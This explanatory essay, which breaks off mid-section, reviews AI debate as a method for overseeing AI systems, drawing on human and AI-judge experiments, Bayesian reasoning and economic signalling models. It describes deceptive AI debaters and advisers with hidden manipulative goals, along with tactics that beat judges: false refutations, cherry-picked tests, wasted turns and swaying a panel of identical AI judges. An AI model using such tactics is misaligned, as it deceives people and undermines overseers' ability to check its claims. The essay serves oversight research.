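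The deceptive debater can deny and reframe just as easily when the honest side explains the balloon. Exposing a broken step should be harder, because a sound explanation has no broken step. But the deceptive debater can pretend to find one, for example by objecting that air compresses and water barely does.

### When opposing arguments cancel out

Suppose a judge is 80% sure that each object swings backward, which is true of the ball but not the balloon. Each debater attacks the judge's belief about one object, and the other debater replies. If every argument changes the odds by a factor of four, the reply exactly undoes the attack. The last row of the table shows the result if deceptive arguments change the odds by only a factor of two.

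| Judge's confidence in the truth | Ball | Balloon |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% |
| After an attack on the judge's belief | 50% | 50% |
| After an equally strong reply | 80% | 20% |
| After both, if deceptive arguments are weaker | 89% | 33% |

If the two sides' arguments are equally strong, the judge returns to their original belief. An honest reply can therefore undo a false refutation of a true belief, but a deceiver's reply can also undo the correction of a misconception. The judge ends up better informed in both cases only if honest arguments are stronger, for instance because the judge can check them.

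*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment in which two opposed messages roughly cancelled each other. A message about the level of agreement among climate scientists raised people's estimates of that agreement by 19.7 percentage points. A misleading message lowered them by 9.0 points when people saw it alone. People who saw the true message and then the misleading one ended only 0.5 points above where they started, although adding the two effects would predict a rise of nearly 11. The misleading message therefore lowered estimates about twice as much when people had just seen the true one, perhaps because their estimates had further to fall.

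A general warning about misleading messages preserved a third of the true message's effect, and a detailed one preserved two-thirds. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* also reports that explaining a misleading technique neutralised the effect of "false-balance" news coverage on how much people thought scientists agreed. These warnings helped the truth because researchers aimed them at the misleading side, but a deceptive debater could issue the same warning about an honest opponent.

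### People who heard both sides

Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on little-known technologies. Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, and 80 questioned a single AI consultant instead. Everyone then chose again.

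In one debate, the deceptive side denied that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The honest side cited Concorde, a supersonic airliner that many judges would have heard of. An opponent can reply easily when it can name a fact the judge recognises.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) because 19 people (20.7%) switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four (4.3%) switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds, but 16 people (20.0%) switched to the right statement and 18 (22.5%) to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points after consultancy, compared with 10 points after debate.

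The people who read debates started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so their gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. By a rough calculation, their final score could be due to chance (p is about 0.2). The lopsided switches are better evidence that debate helped them tell true from false. But no subject experts checked the statements, so some of the answers the researchers counted as true may be disputable.

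In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions about COVID-19. The participants, 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, could question the AI debaters or consultant between rounds. Even broadly correct views could lead people to misjudge some claims. For example, someone who rightly believes in masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

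| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The paper's abstract instead compares debate with consultancy, and reports that accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics. The 15.2-point difference is large mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

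People's confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people did worse after consultancy than if they had reported 50% every time.

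### Protecting true beliefs and correcting false ones

Both studies report the percentages needed to calculate how often judges switched answers when their first answer was right and when it was wrong. The last column counts a switch to the truth as a hit and a switch to a falsehood as a false alarm.

| Study and format | Wrong judges who switched to the truth | Right judges who switched to a falsehood | Sensitivity (d') |
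|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | −0.07 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 0.87 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 0.90 |

In both studies, people were better at telling true arguments from false ones when they heard both sides. But nearly all of the improvement came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right. Judges who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after talking to a consultant who argued for the truth only about half the time.

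In Rahman and colleagues' data, an honest opponent's reply cancelled most of a deceiver's success in changing judges' minds, but a deceiver's reply also cancelled much of an honest debater's success. A lone deceptive consultant talked 51% of the judges who were initially right out of their answers, and a lone honest consultant talked 75% of those who were initially wrong out of theirs. In debates, where another AI defended the judge's first answer, these figures fell to 15% and 45%. The truth advantage grew only from 24 points to 30, and the corresponding rise in sensitivity, from 0.65 to 0.90, could be due to chance.

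At the switching rates in these debates, hearing both sides makes a group more accurate unless more than about three-quarters of its members start out right. Hearing both sides is therefore much safer than hearing from an AI that simply contradicts everyone, which makes a group less accurate when more than about 56% start out right.

Debate results are less encouraging when the truth is counterintuitive. If every judge starts out wrong, the same rates would leave only 35% to 45% of them right afterwards. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who held the wrong general belief improved their score from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they would still have scored higher by guessing.

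Confidence makes misconceptions even harder to correct. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The honest debaters might have done better with different replies. Two AI models labelled the debaters' arguments as citing conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases but as dealing with inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%, so many faulty steps may have gone unexposed.

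### Looking for objections without an opponent

A judge who distrusts an AI's answer could try to check it alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, an older model, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, right.

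Participants' research raised their confidence in the AI's answers, though by less when the answers were wrong. Their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every AI answer (75%). Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. In a debate, an honest opponent would look for the objections these participants missed.

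The AI also gave half the participants a list of questions to research, which did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only 39% of the questions suggested for wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson toward the truth. This suggests that a useful opponent has to find the error for the judge, since telling the judge where to look may not be enough.

The main experiment did not include debates. In a pilot with 192 people, some participants saw one AI-written argument for each answer, but neither side could reply to the other. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

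These results also raise the standard debate has to meet. It is easy to improve on a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, but the AI systems people normally consult are right more often than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people given a leading AI model's best answer.

### A critic that can stay silent

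An opponent in a debate with assigned sides has to object whether or not the other side is right, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that could stay silent. Each of 120 people made four decisions, such as which job candidate to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI adviser. In two of the decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker AI that read the conversation and warned them privately when it suspected manipulation.

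Manipulative advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a drop of 35 points. Honest advisers' success fell by only 8.6 points. The warden's warnings therefore helped people tell manipulative advice from honest advice, and did more than make them suspicious of all advice.

The warden still made mistakes. In the hiring task, it often mistook an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. More importantly, unlike a debater, it had no side to defend. A deceptive debater would warn the judge against any true claim it wanted rejected, so its warnings would not give the judge the same information.

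### AI judges who moved toward their starting beliefs

Replies did not reliably help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no starting belief, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's score, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Claude's results also depended on which belief the researchers had told it to hold. A lone consultant raised its accuracy from 11% to 21% when it started with the mistaken belief and lowered it from 92% to 75% when it started with the correct one. Debate instead moved Claude further toward the belief it started with. This effect was clearest when the final question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered. On those questions, accuracy rose by 7.6 points when Claude started with the correct belief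 and fell by 9.1 points when it started with the mistaken one.

The judge's answers shifted, but it did not get better at telling true from false. The deceptive debater may have given a mistaken judge reasons to keep its view. But the researchers had also told Claude to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so Claude may have kept a mistaken view partly because it was following the first instruction.

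Discussion among AI judges created another problem. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude read a debate and then discussed it. The table shows how often judges in the minority gave up their answer in discussions that did not have to end in agreement. The mixed panels combined several models with different assigned personas.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
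|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When the judges were all copies of the same model, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than mistaken ones, even though they tended to be more confident. On panels of different models, mistaken minorities yielded more often, but the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. A deceptive debater facing identical judges might therefore need to persuade only a majority of them, because that majority could then sway the rest.

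Discussion barely changed the accuracy of groups of people, which stayed at about 62%. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. The researchers later sorted people into groups of three and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. The accuracy of these groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Tricks that went unanswered

A deceiver has the most freedom when the honest side cannot reply or use the same techniques. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one AI explained a true answer neutrally while another argued forcefully for a false one, such as that sharks cannot get cancer. Neither could reply to the other. The judges, which were small open models, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Because only the deceptive side could use persuasive language, these mistakes may be due more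 to style than to any advantage of falsehood.

In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), tricks moved 369 people's verdicts 8.6 points toward whichever side used them, in debates preselected for having swayed an AI judge. These debates included rebuttals, but the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out.

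The result shows that rhetoric can sway verdicts regardless of the truth, but not that it still does so after a good reply. The researchers' statistical model implies that the effects would cancel if both sides used the same technique, but they did not test any such debates.

Recognising a trick might help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side that used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

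Speaking order may also matter, since people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to judge. AI judges in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments tended to favor the second speaker instead.

The judges' explanations suggest that an honest reply should emphasise physical evidence. Judges who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. But better judges may simply have paid more attention to physical evidence, so an experiment would need to test whether directing judges toward it improves their verdicts.

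## What makes a demonstration hard for a deceiver to copy?

Physical evidence helps a judge only if a deceiver can't produce equally convincing evidence for the wrong answer. In a 2017 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for the side that is right, whereas rhetoric and violence work for anyone. Refutation framing seems fairly symmetric, since a debater can use it against any belief, true or false. A demonstration can be either, depending on how much of it the judge can check.

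An honest debater should aim for a verifiable demonstration, whose outcome and relevance the judge can check without trusting the debater who offers it. This requires four conditions:

1. The judge can check the outcome.
2. The outcome would differ if the other side were right.
3. The demonstrator did not choose the set-up after learning the result.
4. The judge can check the step from the outcome to the disputed claim.

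### A key on a string

A judge can test whether a hanging ball swings backward in an accelerating car by dangling a key from a string on a bus. When the bus pulls away, the key swings toward the back. If the deceptive debater were right that a string makes an object lean in the direction the vehicle is going, the key would swing toward the front. Neither debater chooses the bus or the moment. The key is a good stand-in for the ball because both are far denser than air, and a judge who doubts the comparison can tie a ball to the string instead.

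An invented result won't fool a judge who can test it with a key. The deceptive debater would do better to suggest watching the key while the bus brakes. It will swing forward, as the deceptive debater predicted, but the honest debater would predict the same thing, because the key keeps moving while the bus slows down. The judge sees a real result, but it doesn't favour either side.

The deceptive debater could also try several streets and recommend the one with the best result. On a steep downhill street, the key hangs toward the front of a parked bus, and it can still hang toward the front while the bus gently speeds up. A judge can catch this trick by noting where the key hangs before the bus moves, because the key will shift backward from that position as the bus speeds up.

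The same key provides little evidence about how the balloon will move. A deceptive debater might argue that a helium balloon will swing backward because the key did. The judge has checked that the key swung backward, but the inference about the balloon is wrong because the balloon is lighter than the air it displaces. To settle that question, the judge needs to test a helium balloon in a closed car.

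### How far an outcome should move the judge

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much each condition matters. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the outcome if the claim is true ÷ chance of the outcome if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the deceptive debater's argument about the string has left the judge only 20% sure that the ball swings backward, which gives odds of 0.25. The honest debater then reports seeing a key swing backward. The judge thinks a debater on that side would report this 95% of the time if the ball does swing backward and 90% of the time if it doesn't, since a liar would say the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, so the odds rise to 0.26 and the judge's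 confidence rises to 21%.

If the judge does the test instead, the key might appear to swing backward 95% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, allowing for mistakes. The likelihood ratio is now 19, which raises the odds to 4.75 and the judge's confidence to 83%.

The table adds three cases in which one condition fails. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

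| What the judge learns | Chance if the ball swings backward | Chance if it swings forward | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it swings backward, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debater reports that the key swung backward | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| The key swings forward when the bus brakes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| A debater shows the best of 20 filmed attempts | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 28% |
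| The judge tests the key but is only 50% sure that it behaves like the ball | 0.73 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 40% |
| The judge tests the key and knows that it behaves like the ball | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 83% |

The row about filmed attempts assumes that each attempt has a 5% chance of giving a misleading result. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The row about the doubtful key assumes that if the key doesn't behave like the ball, it is equally likely to swing either way.

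Repeating the test would take the judge from 83% to 99% only if errors in the two results were independent. If a slope caused the first error, driving up the same street again would probably repeat it.

### When an AI gives up on a false answer

Some false answers may be too hard for a deceiver to defend. Jones and colleagues told their AI persuaders never to change the answer they were arguing for, but the models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth.

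A concession is therefore very strong evidence that the AI was defending a falsehood. A judge who first thought the AI equally likely to be right or wrong should be about 99% sure it was wrong after it concedes. But concessions are rare, so if the AI never concedes, the same judge should be only about 52% sure that it is right.

Concessions also explain little of the truth advantage. In the 677 conversations the researchers used to measure it, AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Without the 12 conversations that ended in a concession, the figure for false answers rises to 73%. The remaining difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), but leaving those conversations out may understate the advantage, since the models may have conceded to the people who argued best.

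Almost half of all concessions came from one question. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The right answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting because it is halfway to day 10. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. The table shows why that answer is hard to defend.

| Day | Jars filled, if the starter fills one jar on day 10 | Jars filled, if it fills half a jar on day 5 |
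|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 |

A starter that fills half the jar on day 5 will fill the whole jar on day 6, and would need 16 jars by day 10. This argument meets all four conditions even in a text-only debate. The judge can do the doubling and see that the two answers lead to different totals. The question fixes the numbers in advance, and the step from the arithmetic to the answer is obvious. By contrast, a false answer about the ball contradicts only what happens in a car, which the judge can't see from the text.

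Whether an answer can be proved doesn't explain all the concessions. The two questions with the highest concession rates were the sourdough puzzle and one about whether large or small nuts end up on top when someone shakes a mixed container, which no simple calculation can settle. The models may have conceded because they had learned the right answer firmly in training, or because training had made them less likely to mislead people.

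Some of the concessions look more like reluctance to defend a falsehood than defeat in the debate. About a fifth came in the model's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected someone who already agreed with its false answer, which a debater trying to win would have no reason to do. Pressure seems to have mattered too, since models defending falsehoods conceded in 11.0% of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 2.6% of those with people who initially agreed.

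A more determined AI may never concede. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the six questions with the highest concession rates, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended falsehoods. When defending falsehoods, GPT-5 also used misleading statements more often, in 84% of conversations compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A judge therefore can't count on a capable deceiver to concede, but can still do the doubling and find that the starter would need 16 jars.

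### Checkable answers in the hands of ordinary people

In 1986, long before AI debate, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis distinguished matters of judgment from problems whose answers can be shown to be correct within a shared system, such as mathematics or logic. They added that the person with the right answer needs enough ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is right. Groups working on problems with demonstrable answers often follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which one member who understands the problem convinces everyone else.

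Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether groups reason well because of the arguments themselves. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

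After answering each puzzle, the students read a short argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer read a correct argument in 40 cases and switched to the right answer in 18 of them (45%). Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

The students who had solved a puzzle understood it, which could have protected them against almost any argument, so this may not be the enormous truth advantage it looks like. A variation on another puzzle gives better evidence. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, but most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking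 at her.

In one version of the experiment, everyone read an argument for each answer, and 21 of the 50 people who started out wrong (42%) switched to the right answer. The researchers then asked a new group whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer to this question is "cannot be determined", which is also people's first intuition. The same argument for "yes" persuaded only one of the 26 people who had chosen the correct answer (4%).

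This is a rare comparison of the same argument used for a true answer and a false one. Counting those switches as hits and false alarms gives a d' of about 1.6, compared with 0.90 for Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates. However, the argument was written for a different question, so its flaw was easy to find. A deceptive debater would write a new argument for the false answer, and its error might be much harder for a judge to see.

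Trouche and colleagues also let students discuss the original puzzle in groups. The share of students in the analysis with the right answer rose from 22% before the discussion to 63% afterwards. In all 11 groups where at least one member started with the right answer, the whole group adopted it, even though the most confident member had initially been wrong in four of those groups. A correct argument can therefore persuade a more confident opponent, at least when everyone can follow it.

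### How a counterintuitive answer spreads

A judge could accept a true answer because others accept it or because an expert says so. Neither reason requires the answer to be checkable, and a deceiver can appeal to a false majority or a false expert. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) compared these influences with argument, using the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles.

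First, 226 students worked on the puzzles in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Students in half the groups could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' answers. In the discussion groups, the right answer spread even when few people had it at first, such as two out of 14. Looking at answers without discussing them led to no faster improvement than working alone. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at first, and the group never found it.

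In an online experiment, arguments for the right answer to the Linda puzzle were also as persuasive after eight rounds of rewriting as at the start. In each round, people who had changed their minds about the puzzle wrote their own argument for the right answer, and the researchers showed some of those arguments to the next set of participants. People seem to have rebuilt the argument from their own understanding, because 18 of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one.

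It still helped to give the complete argument. Working through both possibilities for Linda's marital status changed the answers of 50% of the people who had started out wrong, compared with 22% for simply stating that her marital status makes no difference. An honest debater should therefore spell out each step for the judge.

Nobody changed their answer when told only that 45 of 50 earlier participants had disagreed with them. When the experimenters announced the right answer without an argument, 39% of the people who had started out wrong accepted it, and 78% did so when they added an argument. But only about a third of those who accepted the bare announcement could then explain why the answer was right. A judge who accepts an answer without being able to explain it has no way of noticing if the next announcement is false.

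### Where demonstrability runs out

These participants were not trying to deceive one another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when people share incentives but disagree. Debaters also disagree, but only one can win, so the deceptive one has a reason to obscure a good argument instead of conceding.

Even cooperative groups don't always adopt the right answer. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs, the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. One possible reason is that some people guess the right answer, so they can't explain it. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have observed group discussions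 directly, so it is unclear how often people with the right answer demonstrate it.

A judge may also reject a valid proof. Jones and colleagues included the true claim that 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1. A debater can prove it by starting with one third equals 0.333… and multiplying both sides by three, which gives 1 = 0.999…. The multiplication is easy to check, but a judge who feels that 0.999… must fall slightly short of 1 may start to doubt that 0.333… is exactly one third. AI persuaders did better denying that 0.999… equals 1 than defending it. They did better arguing for the truth on most of the 30 questions, but this exception shows that a provable answer can be harder to argue for than a false one.

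The sourdough argument avoids this difficulty because it relies only on doubling, which everyone accepts. The proof about 0.999… depends on the usual definition of an infinite decimal, which conflicts with the judge's intuition. An honest debater would have to explain that definition first, which would give a deceptive opponent another step to dispute.

Judges also have to be willing to do the checking. Across Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, while people who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not. But the researchers do not report whether the first group resisted falsehoods in particular or was harder to persuade of anything.

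### Signals that cost a liar more

Economists ask a similar question about markets, where a buyer or an employer has to decide whom to believe. *Good News and Bad News* describes a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence in which talented workers signal their talent through higher education. The signal can work even if employers never observe talent directly, as long as education is more costly or difficult for less talented workers. If everyone could get a degree equally easily, employers couldn't use it to identify talented workers.

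A demonstration can work the same way. Let B be what a debater gains by convincing the judge, and suppose the judge believes whoever gives the demonstration. Only the honest debater will give it if

cost to the honest debater < B < cost to the deceptive debater

Suppose a debater gains 10 points by winning, but loses 2 by running an honest test or 15 by making a convincing fake. Only the honest debater will offer a demonstration, so the judge is right to believe it. But if better video tools reduce the loss from faking to 3, both debaters will offer one. The same happens if the loss stays at 15 but the gain from winning rises to 20. Evidence that a judge can trust on a minor question may therefore be worth faking when a lot depends on the answer.

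An honest debater also won't run a real test if it would lose them more points than winning would earn, say 12 against 10. The judge may then wrongly take the missing test as a bad sign.

Many things that impress judges, including a confident tone, a long reply and technical vocabulary, are about as easy for an AI to produce when it is deceiving as when it is telling the truth. A test the judge can run, such as watching a key on a string as a bus pulls away, is harder for a deceiver to use. If the judge tries it, the deceiver will almost certainly lose, because it has no practical way to make the key swing forward. Proposing the test is therefore some evidence of honesty, although a deceiver might bluff if it expects the judge not to bother.

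### Evidence that debaters can hide but not fake

In other economic models, people can stay silent but cannot lie outright. *What the Seller Won't Tell You (2008)* studies such "persuasion games", in which sellers use verifiable information to influence buyers.

A sceptical buyer can sometimes learn the truth even from one seller. Suppose a laptop's battery lasts 10, 8 or 6 hours, with equal probability, and the seller can publish a certified test. If no seller published a result, buyers would expect the average, 8 hours. A seller with a 10-hour battery would do better by publishing. Buyers would then assume that a silent seller's battery lasts 8 or 6 hours, or 7 on average, so a seller with an 8-hour battery would publish too. Only a seller with a 6-hour battery would gain nothing by publishing, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's battery lasts 6 hours.

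This reasoning depends on the buyer knowing that every seller has a test result. Rappoport (2025) shows in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* that when a sender discloses only part of its evidence, the receiver's suspicion depends on how much evidence they expect the sender to have. A judge who expects every true claim to come with a demonstration would be very suspicious of a debater who offers none. That could hurt an honest debater whose claim is true but hard to demonstrate.

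Competition can reduce the need for such suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competing parties will bring out all the relevant facts. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and understands the parties' motives. If not, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the decision maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

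In a debate, one side wins when the other loses. If the deceptive debater shows the judge a key swinging forward in a braking bus, the honest debater therefore has a strong incentive to show what happens when the bus speeds up. The same incentive works against paltering, because the honest debater gains by supplying the true facts the deceiver left out.

A demonstration favours the truth only if the debaters can't forge the evidence. A filmed key meets this condition only if the judge can rule out editing and hidden magnets. The honest debater must also know the missing fact and be able to prove it. If the only decisive test needs a laboratory that neither debater can use, having an honest debater oppose the deceiver doesn't help. The judge must also understand what the evidence means. A judge who sees a balloon move forward but doesn't know why may still draw the wrong conclusion about the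 ball.

An honest debater may run fewer tests if each one is costly and the opponent might supply evidence anyway. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, an extra informed party can leave a decision maker worse off. People who disagree each expect good new information to bring the other closer to their own view, on average, so a party who expects someone else to inform the decision maker sees less benefit in disclosing. When hiding or falsifying information is the costly part, the model gives the opposite result under some conditions, and each party's openness encourages the other's.

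### How much does the honest debater have to prove?

An honest debater may not have to prove the whole truth. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Lipman and Seppi show that interested parties can reveal all their information even if they can prove very little of it. They give trials and political debates as examples. Their later paper, *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), finds that surprisingly little proof is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences. The decision maker can then reach the right conclusion without knowing much else about what the speakers want or how they will behave.

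Debaters have to prove less when the judge believes any claim that the opponent doesn't refute. If the deceptive debater says that the ball swings forward, the honest debater can refute this with one test in which the ball swings backward, without explaining how air, strings and acceleration work. When the honest debater makes a true claim, the deceptive debater has no real refutation, so the judge believes the claim.

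The rule assumes that judges can recognise a refutation. Let m be the chance that the judge misses a sound refutation of a false claim, and b the chance that the judge accepts a bogus refutation of a true one. True claims survive with probability 1 − b and false ones with probability m, so

truth advantage = 1 − b − m

If the judge can settle each dispute with a key and a string, b and m might both be 5%, which gives a truth advantage of 90 points. If the judge can't tell a sound objection from one that is merely impressive, b might be 50% and m 40%, which gives an advantage of only 10 points. The advantage disappears when b and m add up to 100%.

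For example, someone could object that a bubble in water can't explain a balloon in air because water barely compresses. This objection could raise b if the judge only reads it, but a judge who has tried the float in the bottle has a reason to dismiss it.

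## Can debate rules help a judge who cannot check the whole argument?

A simple physical demonstration can settle one small dispute, but an honest debater may need an argument with hundreds of steps, far more than the judge has time to check. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this situation. The honest debater points to a false step in the opponent's argument, asks the opponent to justify it, and then points to a false step in that justification. The dispute gets narrower each round until the judge can settle it directly.

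### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose a deceptive debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater asks how many of them are in each half of the range. The deceiver says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is correct, so the honest debater disputes the first. The deceiver now says three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The judge only has to check the five numbers from 6 to 10, and finds that 7 is the only prime. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million would take about 20 rounds.

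Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The deceptive debater can't admit this, and says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They continue until their disagreement narrows to the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

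Lying also gets harder when the deceiver has to commit to one lie. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when any wrong digit from the judge counted as a win for the liar.

The method depends on the judge being right about the last small claim. A judge who thinks that 9 is prime would accept the deceiver's count of two primes from 6 to 10. The honest debater also must know which half of the range contains the error. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could settle a very large class of problems in front of a judge who makes only quick checks, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's checks are correct.

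### Debates that end too soon

Even a judge who reasons perfectly can reach the wrong answer if the debate is too short. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts. Lying doesn't help them, because the judge can check a disputed fact and penalise the liar. If the honest debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, optimal play leads to the truth, but if they are even one turn short, the result can be completely wrong.

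Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a claim is true only if five facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each fact a 50% chance. An honest debater with three turns can establish only three of them, so the judge ends up 25% confident in a claim that is true. The deceptive debater only has to avoid mentioning the other two facts.

Other debates are unstable. If five switches each reverse the state of a lamp, a judge who knows the positions of only four still has no idea whether the lamp is on. A judge with different starting beliefs may feel confident after every turn yet change sides each time.

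A deceiver can also waste the honest debater's turns by raising plausible problems that take time to answer. In the debate about the balloon, for example, the deceiver could object that air is compressible and water is not. The honest debater can answer this objection, but may then have no turn left to explain why the balloon moves forward.

The model gives better results when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence first, and the speaking order makes no difference. But a short debate still favours whichever side has the strongest individual points. Suppose the truth has 20 supporting facts worth one point each, and the false answer has three worth three points each. The full evidence favours the truth by 11 points, but after three turns each the deceptive debater leads by six.

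Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed this warning sign, because the AI judges tended to favour the second speaker.

### Quotations the judge can trust

A debate about a written text can use quotations in place of pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people debated the answer to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. Many of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words came from the story.

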